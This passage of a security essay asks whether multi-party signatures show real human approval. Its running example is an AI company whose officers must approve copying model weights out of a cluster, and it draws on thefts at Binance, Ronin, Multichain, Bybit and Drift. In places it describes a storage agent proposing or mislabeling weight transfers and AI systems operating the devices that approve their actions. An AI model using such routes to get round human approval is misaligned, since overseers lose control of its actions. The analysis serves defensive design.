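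The objection is right about who bears the consequences, because a legal rule can make a person liable for what they sign. But no rule can make it true that Miss L'Estrange read the small print, and the court didn't claim otherwise. Scrutton said it was immaterial whether she had read it, because her signature bound her either way. The exceptions for fraud and misrepresentation likewise require judges to find out what the signer was told, because the signature alone doesn't establish it.

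What actually happened matters more to the AI company than to the seller of slot machines. The seller wanted to know who would pay for a broken machine, and a firm rule about signatures settles that easily. The company adopted its quorum to stop bad transfers. If malware signs with three officers' shares, the company can declare the officers responsible, but that won't undo the transfer of the weights.

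People can also genuinely authorize something without satisfying the rule. Faden and Beauchamp describe Carol, a 19-year-old who, after long thought, donates a kidney to her injured twin. She authorizes the operation in every ordinary sense, but her consent is not effective because her state sets the age of consent to surgery at 21. Similarly, all five officers could agree on an urgent transfer in a meeting but be unable to sign it because three of them have lost their devices.

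Faden and Beauchamp use both kinds of error to compare consent rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better if it produces more autonomous authorizations, turns away fewer of them, and lets through fewer approvals that aren't autonomous. They don't think anyone can rationally fix a minimum success rate. They allow institutions to weigh cost and efficiency, but anyone who wants to depart from the autonomous standard bears the burden of proof. This is a sensible way to judge a quorum rule too. Raising the threshold from three to four makes it harder to steal a quorum, but it also lets two lost devices block a legitimate transfer.

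### The nuclear two-person rule

The two-officer crew in a US missile launch center is a well-known quorum that works without some of the seven premises. The officers receive a launch order, compare its codes with sealed codes from a safe, and turn their keys together in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Their job is to authenticate the order and carry it out, not to judge whether the war is a good idea. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

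In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, the president authorizes the launch and the crew complies. The two-person rule still suits its purpose, which is to keep a single officer from launching a missile without an order. For that, two different people must hold and turn the keys themselves, with no intruder forcing them. Each officer must also see the order and know how to check it. They must judge the codes independently, so that one officer's error doesn't become the other's, but they don't need to judge the merits of the launch. A crew that debated the merits would weaken deterrence, which relies on crews carrying out valid orders.

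The premises a quorum needs therefore depend on what the organization wants from it. Suppose the AI company's board has decided to move the weights to a named site, and the officers only confirm that the request matches the decision. They are then in much the same position as the launch crew. They have to check the destination address against the board's resolution, but they don't have to reconsider the board's reasons.

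If the storage agent came up with the transfer itself, the officers have no earlier human decision to check the request against. They are the first people to consider whether the weights should leave the cluster, so the company needs all seven premises. A procedure modeled on the launch center would be wrong here, because the officers could follow it perfectly and confirm only that the request came from the agent.

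## Whether the key holders acted at all

A threshold signature verifies whether or not the holders used their key shares themselves, so treating it as proof of genuine authorization assumes that they did. Someone else may have stolen the shares or sent requests to a service that signs with them. The organization may have set up such a service to sign any message that fits a policy, so that nobody decides whether to sign each one. A holder may also have let another person, a program or a device use a share, which makes it a delegated key.

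### Stolen keys

Threshold schemes tolerate the theft of up to m − 1 shares, and holders can lower the risk further by keeping their shares on dedicated hardware, but that hardware can fail too. Coldcard is a small device built to store Bitcoin keys and sign with them. ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026) traces a series of thefts to a firmware error from March 2021, which made the device create keys from a predictable software generator instead of the random-number generator on its chip. Anyone who can reproduce the generator's output can compute the keys without touching the device. In July 2026, thieves took about $70 million from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. After three more waves, Fortune (2026) put the losses at 1,816 bitcoin.

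Many of the victims had wallets that needed only one signature. A threshold would have protected them if their other keys came from a different product. But if three officers had all created their keys on the faulty model, a thief could have obtained enough keys to meet the threshold while the devices were still in the officers' desk drawers.

### The Binance theft

The largest cryptocurrency theft so far seems to have involved no stolen signing key. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, keeps part of its customers' money in hot wallets, which stay online so withdrawals can go out quickly. Crypto Valley Journal explains that at such exchanges, a signing system checks each withdrawal against internal policies and then signs it with the wallet's key.

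On October 29, 2026, about $6.3 billion left Binance's wallets, most of it within about 20 minutes. The FBI has blamed North Korea, which denies it. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) summarizes the account of the break-in in Binance's initial report, published on November 3. In June, an engineer on the team that runs the wallet systems installed a tampered copy of a common developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the intruders had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September they put another engineer through fake job interviews and got him to download a coding assignment containing malware onto his work computer. By October 20 they controlled two more engineers' machines. One held a credential for launching programs on Binance's servers, and on October 29 the intruders used it to reach the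 internal service that signs for the wallets. According to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews*, this let them make transfers outside the normal withdrawal process.

The blockchain records fit this account. TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, found that in roughly 30 minutes the attacker got valid signatures from wallets on ten blockchains, which don't all use the same kind of key or the same method of signing. IBTimes Australia's *Binance Hack Explained* reports TRM's conclusion that the attacker had most likely gained control of the signing system. An attacker with that control would not have needed to steal the many separate keys behind those signatures.

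Some of this is preliminary. Binance says its investigation is ongoing and its findings will be independently reviewed. Binance estimates the loss at $6.34 billion, TRM at $6.36 billion on ten blockchains, and Elliptic, another tracing firm, at $6.43 billion on eleven.

An ordinary transfer carries a signature on its exact amount and destination. The signatures on the transfers that stole funds from Binance proved only that someone had signed them with the wallets' keys, not that a customer had asked for a withdrawal, that the service had applied its policy, or that anyone at Binance had decided to send the money. Binance routinely uses the same keys to sign genuine withdrawals, and a blockchain that checks only the signature accepts genuine and fraudulent transfers alike.

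If the keys stayed where they were, the theft was not forgery as cryptographers define it, because the intruders got their signatures by requesting them from the signing service.

On Ethereum, one of the ten blockchains, a single signature let the intruders make more than one transfer. Since May 2025, a rule called EIP-7702 has let an Ethereum wallet sign an authorization for a program to act as the wallet. The signed message contains the program's address, a number for the blockchain and a value that must exactly match the wallet's transaction counter, but no recipient or amount. A busy wallet's counter keeps advancing, so the intruders obtained 50 authorizations for 50 consecutive values. One matched, and about three minutes later their program took roughly $2.5 billion in one transaction. The program could also take new deposits without another signature until Binance revoked the authorization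 almost four hours later.

TRM interprets the batch of 50 as a sign that the attacker had limited time or had to go through a request system. The batch is weaker evidence than the spread across ten blockchains, because a thief who had the key itself would also have had to deal with the moving counter.

Binance says the program received "partial execution rights" over the wallet. Crypto Valley Journal reports that the EIP-7702 specification warns that such a program gets unrestricted access to the account. Anyone who approves such a message therefore authorizes whatever the program does next.

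### Signing by policy

Automatic signing can still be authorized, because people can approve a class of actions in advance, as a customer does with a standing order at a bank. The AI company's officers might adopt a policy under which a service signs any transfer of log files to the backup site. If they understand what the policy allows, they have authorized those transfers, including those made while they are asleep.

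The officers have authorized only a class of requests, which the service identifies by a few fields in each request. If the policy checks only the file label and the destination, a request to send model weights to an approved destination will pass if the weights are labeled as log files. This can happen without a break-in if a storage agent applies the wrong label. The policy also needs protection, because a person who can add an address to the list of approved destinations doesn't need an officer's key. The signature doesn't show which version of the policy was in force, or whether the service checked the policy at all.

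After the Binance theft, TRM recommended that exchanges reject EIP-7702 authorizations they don't expect and treat a request for many in a row as a sign of intrusion. It also recommended separate signing systems and approval paths for different blockchains and types of wallet. Separation seems more useful, because a rule against unexpected authorizations wouldn't have stopped the ordinary transfers on the other nine blockchains, while separate systems would have forced the intruders to break in several times.

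### Machine thresholds and officers' quorums

It isn't clear whether Binance kept its hot-wallet keys whole or split them into shares. Splitting them would have helped little if the servers holding the shares all signed whatever the same service sent them.

Many companies split keys among servers, usually calling this multi-party computation, or MPC. Suppose the AI company stores three key shares on three servers, any two of which can sign. The officers apply their own three-of-five rule by pressing "approve" on an internal web page. A program records their approvals in a database and, after the third, sends the message to the servers for signing.

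The company now has two thresholds, one for officers and one for servers, and the signature is evidence only that the servers met theirs. An intruder who writes three false approvals into the database gets a valid signature without involving any officer or stealing any key shares. The officers have no key shares, so they aren't key holders in this arrangement.

*ChainIT Transaction Truth* (Tacl, Koepp and colleagues, 2026), a white paper promoting a commercial product, states that reaching an MPC threshold never substitutes for authority within the organization, and neither does proof that the servers run approved code. A decision by the right officers doesn't produce a signature, either. People easily confuse the signing threshold with the organization's approval rule because both take the form "m of n", and a salesperson can truthfully say of either that no single party can move the assets.

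A company can tie the servers' signature to the officers' approval. Each officer gets her own key pair and signs the request, and each server checks three officers' signatures before it contributes its partial response. False entries in the database then can't make a server sign. An intruder who controls two servers can still skip the check, which is a serious risk if all three servers run the same software under one administrator's account. It is safer for the release program to check the officers' signatures itself. The company should also keep those signatures, because the servers' combined signature looks the same whether or not the officers took part.

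### A person behind a compromised computer

Once every officer has a key, the weak point is the computer she uses it on. *A Complete Characterization of Secure Human-Server Communication* (Basin, Radomirović and Schläpfer, 2015) identifies which combinations of people, devices and channels allow a person to communicate securely with a distant server over an insecure network. The most common arrangement, in which everything a person sends passes through a computer, fails if an attacker controls that computer, because the server can't tell the person's messages from the computer's.

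People can't compute digital signatures in their heads, so an officer can contribute only what she types, and her laptop receives all of it. Suppose the laptop shows her a request for a routine backup, and she types "yes" and her password. The laptop can instead attach the password to a request to copy the weights. The server receives the same bits it would have received if she had approved the copying, so any rule that accepts her real approvals must also accept this forged one. A longer password doesn't help, and neither does a one-time code from her phone if the code is valid for any request.

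What helps is a channel that the laptop doesn't control. The officer could have a separate device whose public key the server already knows. She reads the request on the device and presses a button, and the device signs the request. The signed message can then travel through the laptop, which can block it but can't change it without invalidating the signature. (The device also needs a trusted display, or she may press the button for the wrong request.)

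A cheaper solution is for the company to give her a sheet of paper in advance, with a different secret code for each action. If she types the code for a backup, the laptop can't turn it into the code for copying the weights. This works for a short menu of actions, but no sheet can list every possible destination address. She can also give her approval in person at the security office.

In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for AI agents that control the computer a person uses to approve the agents' actions. They found that even a trusted device is not enough unless it can attest that it generated its own key.

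### Delegated and encumbered keys

An officer can also willingly give up control of her key share. For example, she may give an AI assistant a copy so that it can handle requests that arrive at night. Nobody can then distinguish the assistant's signatures from hers.

The company might ask each officer to prove from time to time that she still knows her key. The standard proof resembles a Schnorr signature. In the small example from earlier, the secret is 7 and the public key is 72. The officer picks a random number, say 3, and sends 8^3, which is 100 modulo 103. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 5. She answers 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which is 4 modulo 17. The verifier computes 8^4 and 100 × 72^5 modulo 103 and accepts because both equal 79.

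This is convincing because anyone who could answer two different challenges after the same first step could work out the secret. If the challenge were 6, the answer would be 3 + 6 × 7 = 45, which reduces to 11. The challenges differ by 1 and the answers by 11 − 4 = 7, which is the secret. But the argument shows only that the secret is held by the officer or by the equipment that answers for her.

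*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar et al., 2023) describes keys that exist only inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. A program in that environment can pass the proof on the officer's behalf and still restrict how she uses the key. For example, it might sign her requests on weekdays and a stranger's on weekends. The paper calls such a key encumbered. Encumbrance makes it practical to sell a vote or a login, because the buyer can inspect the program and doesn't have to trust the seller. An officer could also use MPC to encumber her key share, by splitting it with an outsider so that neither can use it alone, and the company would see no difference.

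As a remedy, Kelkar and co-authors propose a proof of *complete* knowledge, which shows that the holder can use the key without restriction. In one version, a trusted execution environment certifies that it has given the holder the key itself. Another version relies on the speed of cryptocurrency-mining chips.

This solves only part of the problem for a quorum. Nobody can hold the officer to a secret bargain about when to use her key, since she can always use it on her own. But she can also give copies to as many assistants as she likes. If the key never leaves a device, she can't copy it, but the device's software determines when it signs. In that sense every hardware-protected key is encumbered, and the company needs to know what conditions the software places on signing.

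### What attestation and a fingerprint add

A company can use device attestation to check whether an officer acted. A secure chip in a phone or security key generates the officer's key pair, then signs a statement about it with a separate key that the manufacturer installed. Depending on the device, the statement can attest that the chip generated the key, that the key can't leave the chip, and that each use requires a fingerprint. The company checks the manufacturer's signature before it registers the officer's public key.

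Without this check, if the officer's new public key passes through a compromised laptop during registration, the laptop can replace it with its own key. The company would then accept the laptop's signatures as the officer's. Attestation prevents this swap because the laptop can't get a manufacturer's statement for a key it made itself. However, the laptop could still pass along a genuine statement from an intruder's phone. Attestation identifies a type of device but not its owner, so someone from the security office should watch the officer register her phone.

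Attestation also doesn't show that the software is free of errors. The Coldcards with the faulty firmware were genuine, and attestation would have confirmed only that they were running that firmware.

If a company wants an attested device behind every approval, a multisig of ordinary signatures is a simpler choice than FROST. The secure chips in phones generally make ordinary signatures, not FROST's partial responses, and a share that a dealer computed elsewhere isn't a key that the device generated.

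The fingerprint check is most useful when the device requires it for every signature. Some phones let an app use a key for a set time after the owner unlocks it, and malware could sign many messages in that time. If each signature needs a touch, an intruder on the company's servers can't obtain the officers' signatures by sending requests, as the Binance intruders did with the signing service. (The exchange itself couldn't have used this protection for routine withdrawals, since the purpose of a hot wallet is that nobody has to touch anything.)

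Still, the touch may not be the officer's. The phone accepts any fingerprint on file, and she can add her assistant's. Many phones also accept a passcode, which is easy to share, unless the app forbids it. If a device requires only a button press, she could build a machine to press it. Breckenridge and colleagues leave such machines out of their analysis. They consider the need for one a significant barrier to delegation, and argue that a person could hardly claim not to have known that an AI system was physically operating her device. That argument would help the company decide whom to blame, but only after it had lost the weights.

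These checks also don't show whether people read what they approve. If an officer touches the sensor whenever her phone buzzes, her signature will still pass all of them, because she used her own key share on her own device.

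## Whether the keys belong to different people

Suppose the AI company has established that the holder of each key share used it herself. The request to copy the weights carries three valid signatures, but one officer holds two of the key shares, so only two people have approved the request when the rule requires three.

Anyone can check that five public keys are different, but that doesn't show that they belong to five people, since one laptop can generate five key pairs in less than a second. Separate devices aren't much better evidence. Five attested keys may all come from one phone, and one person can own five phones. Five user accounts may depend on one administrator who can reset all the passwords. Even five different people may not have separate interests. Two might be married, or three might own shares in the firm that runs the destination server.

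This condition concerns natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, and some rules on AI oversight explicitly require two of them. Whether those people have separate interests affects how freely and independently they judge, but not how many of them there are.

### Counting the people in a quorum

The effective number of people is the size of the smallest group whose shares together reach the threshold m. When each share has a single holder, this number is easy to find by counting people, from the largest holder down, until their combined shares reach m.

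Suppose that under the company's 3-of-5 rule, A holds two shares, B holds two and C holds one. Nobody holds three shares alone, but any two of them together hold at least three, so the effective number of people required is two. In practice the company has a 2-of-3 rule, even if its policy document specifies 3-of-5.

A company's records may not show that one person holds more than one key. Suppose three people hold the keys to a 3-of-5 multisig, and two of them hold two keys each. Of the ten ways to choose three keys, four use one key from each person. In the other six, two people produce all three signatures. An auditor who looks at the multisig sees three different keys either way.

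A share counts for everyone who can use it, whether or not the register lists them. If an administrator can restore three officers' keys from a backup, the effective number is one. If an officer delegates a key to an assistant, the key counts for both of them. If A and B can both use the same two keys and no others, they have two shares between them, not four. Finding another way to access a share can lower the effective number but never raise it, so a figure that assumes one user per share is a best case.

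### The Sybil argument

The company cannot tell from the keys alone whether they belong to different people. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) argued that doing so is practically impossible among strangers on a large network. He distinguishes an entity, such as a person or a computer, from the identities it presents to others. A typical identity is a hash of a public key. It stays the same across messages and nobody else can forge it, but one entity can make as many as it likes. Using several identities to pose as several participants is called a Sybil attack.

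Someone who wants to know whether two identities belong to different entities can ask a trusted authority, test the identities directly, or rely on other participants to vouch for them. Douceur proves limits on how well direct testing and vouching can work.

A direct test has to set a task that two entities can do and one can't. For example, each identity might be given a random number and have one minute to find other numbers that, when hashed together with it, produce a result ending in n zero bits. Each additional zero bit doubles the expected work. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ten times that participant's computing power can pass as ten participants. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, or a single computer can solve the puzzle for any number of identities, one after another.

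Vouching has similar problems. If q existing participants must vouch for a newcomer, q dishonest participants can admit any number of false identities. An attacker can also fool honest vouchers who run their tests at different times. For example, if there are 100 honest participants and a newcomer needs ten vouchers, an attacker with one participant's resources can present a different identity to each group of ten in turn and gain ten identities.

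Companies run into the vouching problem when they replace a holder. Suppose A controls two of the five keys, C leaves, and any two of the remaining keys can approve a new one. A can then approve a third key that A also controls. With three of the five keys, A can sign alone.

Douceur's argument is about strangers, but the company knows its officers, so it can act as its own trusted authority. The list of public keys can't replace that authority. Making another key takes almost no effort, so even requiring all five keys to sign at the same moment doesn't limit how many of them one person holds. Later researchers mostly found no way around the need for an authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either proposed some form of certification or stated the problem without solving it.

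Physical presence is a better test than computing power because each person has exactly one body. If five people are in a room at the same time, no one can be posing as two of them. However, someone has to be there to observe this, and everyone else has to rely on that observer. A video call is weaker evidence because software can now generate convincing faces and voices in real time.

### Ronin

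Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game, Axie Infinity. A bridge for moving assets between Ronin and Ethereum released money when five of nine validators signed a withdrawal. According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's postmortem of a March 2022 theft, Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine. The smallest number of organizations that could approve a withdrawal should therefore have been two, since Sky Mavis still needed one outside signature.

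In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO, a community organization that ran another validator, for help handling a surge of users. Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain a fifth signature. This effectively reduced the number of separate parties needed to approve a transaction to one.

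On March 23, 2022, attackers who had compromised a Sky Mavis employee used that access to reach the company's four validators. They got the fifth signature through a server that Sky Mavis ran for fee-free transactions. In two withdrawals they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar. *Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) notes that the bridge's program worked as written, because it received five valid signatures.

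Ronin responded by adding validators, aiming for 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. Extra keys help only if other people control them and the threshold also rises. With 21 validators and a threshold of five, a company with four keys would still need only one more.

### Multichain

Multichain, another bridge, used a threshold scheme in which separate servers, called nodes, each generated and kept one key share. Before Multichain collapsed, *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment*, by Lavi_54 and dabar_90, reported that 11 of the bridge's 21 nodes had to sign and that members of Multichain's team ran many of the nodes. In *Cross-Chain Bridge Assessment Process*, Multichain described the nodes as "independent entities" and claimed that an attacker would need more than two-thirds of them, which would be at least 15 of the 21.

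Whichever figure was right, one person effectively controlled all 21 of Multichain's key shares, even though they were on 21 nodes. In July 2023 the project announced that Chinese police had detained its chief executive and that the servers ran under his personal cloud account, as The Block reported in *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China*. Police had taken him from his home on May 21. Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023) quotes the project's statement that the node operators then found their access keys revoked, and that nobody on the team could log in to the servers.

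On July 7, someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge's wallets. Two days later, according to the project, the executive's sister transferred about $220 million in remaining user assets to wallets she controlled. Multichain had claimed that its nodes also used trusted execution environments, but these evidently didn't prevent the transfers.

Much of this account rests on the project's own statement. One customer, the Fantom Foundation, sued, alleging that Multichain's user agreement had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". It won by default because the Multichain companies didn't take part. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court judge who assessed the damages therefore set out the facts mainly as Fantom asserted them and made no finding on the merits.

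The problem at the Ronin bridge was an old entry in a list of permissions, and the problem at the Multichain bridge was the ownership of a cloud account. An inspector who looked only at the keys would have missed both, and to find them would also have had to ask who could log in to each signing machine and who could lock everyone else out.

### Counts of shared control

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people behind the keys of real multisigs. The available figures are for addresses, which identify accounts on a blockchain. Tesseract Academy's *USDC Has a Different Upgrade Key on Every Chain* (2026), a self-published census, traced who could replace the code of 656 blockchain programs. For 335 of them, the tracing ended at a multisig, and eight of those multisigs required only one signature. In these eight cases, one person can authorize a replacement even if every key has a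 different holder.

For the other 327 programs, the threshold gives only an upper limit on how many people must approve. The census stops there because "an address is not a person". Conversely, another 132 programs seemed to depend on a single key, but an institution may have split such a key among several people with a threshold scheme.

People who belong to several multisigs are easier to detect, provided they use the same address in each. *Funding Is Not Identity (2026)*, a blog post about linking blockchain accounts, grouped five governance wallets of an organization called Scroll DAO because the same owners appeared repeatedly. Such overlap matters when an organization requires approval from two multisigs as separate checks. If the same three people form a quorum in both, they can give both approvals.

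Ahmadvand and colleagues examined 72 bridge incidents between June 2021 and July 2026. In 11 of them, attackers obtained enough signers' keys to approve a release, with reported losses of about $1.1 billion. This category covers any theft of a quorum, including cases where the attackers had to steal keys from several people. Their scoring system gives a bridge the lowest score, however good the rest of its security is, if a single party controls the signers or can replace them without delay.

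### Ways to check the people

The simplest remedy is to check each holder's identity at enrollment. Someone compares the officer's face with her passport and staff record, makes sure she isn't already enrolled under another name, and watches her register her device. This shows that five different people each had a key on the day they registered. For a company with five officers, the check is inexpensive and fairly reliable, but it can't detect what happens afterward. If the third officer gives her device and passcode to the fourth a week later, the register stays the same and signatures from her key still verify. Someone who wants two keys can also recruit a friend to enroll and then collect the friend's device. Likewise, a perfect identity check on whoever ran Axie DAO's validator would not have revealed a permission Axie DAO granted later.

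A key ceremony is a scripted event at which people create or use a key in front of witnesses. The best known involves the root key of the domain name system (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Computers that verify signed DNS answers trace the signatures back to this key. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in secure hardware at two sites in the United States and normally holds four ceremonies a year. At each site, seven volunteers from the internet community have physical keys to safe-deposit boxes that contain smart cards, and the hardware needs at least three of the cards. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies and publishes the script.

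These ceremonies give better evidence than an enrollment check because the volunteers appear together each time ICANN uses the root key. This is in effect the simultaneous test from Douceur's argument, applied to people instead of computers. A company that holds a ceremony only when it creates its key has evidence of who was present that day, but no such evidence for later signatures.

Even the root key's volunteers can hand over their keys. In April 2020, when the pandemic kept volunteers from traveling, some sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes holding the smart cards while the volunteers followed remotely. ICANN did this openly and for a good reason, but the smart cards worked just as they would have with the volunteers in the room, and only the public record shows that they were absent.

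Both remedies assume that somebody is allowed to know who the holders are. In many cryptocurrency projects, the holders know one another only by online names. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes credentials that such projects could use. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. She can use it to prove to a website that she is a real person without revealing who she is. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same on later visits, but nobody can connect it to the pseudonyms she uses elsewhere.

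If a project required a credential for each key, a person who tried to register two keys would appear twice under the same pseudonym. The project would have to accept credentials from only one issuer, or make sure that nobody used credentials from two. It would learn that the key holders were different people, but not whether they were the right people or worked for the same company.

The issuer checks that someone is a person when it gives out the credential. After that, using the credential shows only that somebody has access to it, unless the system checks the user's face or fingerprint again. A holder could therefore sell her credential along with her key. The World project issues a credential after scanning a person's irises. The scan makes it hard to get a second credential, but it can't by itself stop the owner from letting someone else use the first.

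The AI company knows its officers by name, so it gains little from such credentials. It would do better to repeat the identity check for important requests. Requests to copy model weights out of the cluster should be rare, so three officers could bring their devices to the security office and sign there. Between requests, the company should review who can administer or restore each device and which old permissions still work.

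### Five officers and one executive

Suppose the company's five officers are different people, each with one device that nobody else can use, but they all report to the same executive.

If the executive can also change the list of holders, she could have the security office register new keys in the names of three absent officers and keep the devices herself. The effective number of people would then fall to one, as it did at Multichain. Changes to the list therefore need a rule at least as strict as the rule for signing, and preferably a waiting period during which the existing officers can object.

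If she can't change the list, the effective number is three, as the rule requires. She can't move the weights alone, because three other people have to sign, and any of them can refuse or go to the board. But she decides their pay and promotions, and she may be their only source of information about the transfer. If she tells all five that it is routine, and three sign to avoid arguing with her, the transfer still has signatures from three different people.

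## Whether the signers saw the action they signed

Three different officers, each using her own device, may have signed the request to copy the weights while thinking they were approving something else. Each officer reads a description on a screen, but her device signs a string of bits that she doesn't see and couldn't interpret, so the signature verifies even if the description is wrong.

### What you see is what you sign

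Security engineers call the missing requirement "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS), a phrase researchers usually trace to a 1998 article by Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen. Nobody can meet it literally, because a signer never sees the bits, only one of their possible representations, as Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*. Software, fonts and settings determine how the bits appear, so another computer may display the same bits as something else.

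Alsaid and Mitchell, in *Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures*, describe how an ordinary document can contain a small program that changes the text on the screen. A contract could show a price of 1,000 euros this month and 10,000 next month, and the signature would stay valid because the file itself hasn't changed. One commercial product avoids this by turning the document into a picture, which the signer views and signs. That works for a contract, which a person will read, but not for the request to copy the weights, because the release program needs fields it can execute.

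Lioy and colleagues propose to define the requirement by comparing two displays. Let F_S stand for everything the signer's computer does to turn the bits into an image, and F_V for what the verifier's computer does. They require

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc),

where ≡ means "has the same meaning", at any later time and on any computer. The two images don't have to look identical. A faxed order is still an order if the print is poor but complete and unambiguous.

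This definition suits contracts, which a second person reads. No second person reads the officers' request, because the release program acts directly on the bits. Each officer's display therefore has to match what the program will do, rather than what another display shows.

### The message, its rendering and its effect

For a request that a program will execute, it helps to distinguish the signed message M, the rendering D(M) shown on the signer's screen, and the effect E(M) of executing M. Each pair must match, but what counts as a match differs from pair to pair.

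The rendering must come from the same bits that the key signs. This fails if the screen and the signing device receive different messages, or if malicious code changes the message after the signer has looked at it. Different actions must also look different:

if E(M) ≠ E(M′), then D(M) ≠ D(M′).

A screen that shows only the first six characters of a destination address breaks this rule, even though everything it shows is true. The screen can leave out a serial number, because two messages with the same effect are allowed to look the same.

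The rendering must also describe the message's effect correctly, which requires knowledge of the program that will execute it. For example, the number 1 in a field could mean "encrypt the copy" or "delete the original", depending on that program's rules.

Finally, the message must specify exactly what will be done. If the officers sign a request to copy the "latest" model, the same signature could release one model today and a more capable one next month. Identifying the model by a hash of its weights prevents this.

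### Bybit

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and at least three people had to sign each transfer. On February 21, 2025, thieves took assets worth about $1.5 billion from the wallet, including 401,347 ether. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the thieves deceived the signers.

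Bybit's signers used the website of Safe, a widely used multisig service. The thieves had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the site's code, but the site worked as usual for other customers. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transfer from the cold wallet, the altered code sent her device a different message from the one shown on the page. After she signed it, the code put the original transaction back and attached her signature to it.

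The page showed a routine internal transfer. Rivas and colleagues infer from the code that the later signers saw this too, and Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained $50M from a DeFi Protocol Through Role Escalation* agrees that the signers saw the original details. But their devices signed an instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet. Once that instruction ran, the thieves could take everything without another signature.

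The signers had one more chance to notice the altered message, on their devices. It isn't clear which models they used. Some would have shown only a hash, while others would have listed the technical fields of the real message. Rivas and colleagues compared the original and altered messages, and both were largely long strings of digits and letters, so a hurried reader could easily confuse them. The most important difference was one field that had changed from 0 to 1, which let an outside program run with the wallet's own powers. Even an expert might have accepted that, since Bybit had deliberately signed a transaction of this kind in January.

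The later signatures added no check because every signer relied on the same website. The second signer saw the same routine transfer as the first, and her device also signed the thieves' message. If Bybit had required five signatures, five people could have examined the same false page. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* identifies this shared interface as the point of failure.

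A computer could, however, have detected that the first signature didn't verify against the transaction that the site showed the second signer. Safe's server seems to have accepted the signature anyway, and Rivas and colleagues found that Safe has since added a check. With that check in place, the thieves would have had to store the real message on the server, but their code controlled the page and could still have hidden the message from the other signers.

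### Drift

Drift is a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain. Any two members of its five-person Security Council could immediately change the exchange's settings. On April 1, 2026, attackers used approvals from two members to give themselves administrative control. They then removed safeguards and withdrew about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). Drift later put the loss at $295 million in its *Recovery Plan for Affected Users*.

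The two members had signed in advance. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after signing (Crowell & Moring, *Drift Protocol Exploit*, 2026). A feature called a durable nonce (unrelated to the random nonces in FROST) removes this limit so people can sign offline and submit the transaction later. The signed transaction then stays valid until someone authorized to change the nonce does so.

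BlockSec's timeline suggests that the attackers had two approvals by March 23. On March 27 Drift changed the council's membership, which made those approvals useless. By March 30 the attackers again had two approvals, under the new membership. Garcia (2026) wrote in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* that the council had approved transactions that would happen "weeks later", but the approvals the attackers used were at most about five days old.

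It is less clear what the members thought they were signing. Drift said the attackers had obtained the approvals "likely through targeted social engineering or transaction misrepresentation", according to a statement quoted by the security firm Cyfrin. Drift also saw no evidence that anyone had stolen the secret phrases behind the members' keys, according to Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack*. BlockSec says the change of membership may have helped the attackers, because members would have expected administrative requests around that time.

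In an update later in April, Drift said the attackers had posed as a trading firm for about six months and may have infected contributors' devices. Drift called these findings preliminary, though The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* calls the update Drift's full post-mortem. In June, Drift (2026) reported that the security company Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group. Neither the April update nor the June report describes what the signers saw on their screens.

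The members therefore most likely mistook the transactions for routine ones, but Drift hasn't established this publicly. Cyfrin reports that all the signers used cold wallets, which makes this explanation more plausible, because malware on a laptop could have prepared a misleading request, but a person would normally still have had to confirm it on the separate device. The signers' use of cold wallets also means that separate devices alone were not enough to protect Drift.

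### The time between approving and executing

Even an accurate display can describe an action only as it stands when the signer approves it. Suppose the officers approve copying the weights to an outside auditor's machine on Monday, and the company dismisses the auditor on Wednesday. If the signature is still unused on Friday, the agent can submit it then, even though the officers did not approve giving the weights to a dismissed auditor.

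The transactions that the Drift signers approved specified who would receive administrative control but let the attackers choose when. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, by the law firm Travers Smith, compares the approvals to a pre-signed blank cheque, though an undated cheque is perhaps a closer comparison.

The delay also hid the attack from the rest of the council. In Drift's system, members approve a proposal stored on the blockchain, where anyone can inspect it. With ordinary transactions, the attackers would have had to publish the proposal and the first approval within about 90 seconds of obtaining that approval. If they still needed a second approval, the proposal would have been visible while they waited for it. Durable nonces let them keep both approvals private and publish them almost together.

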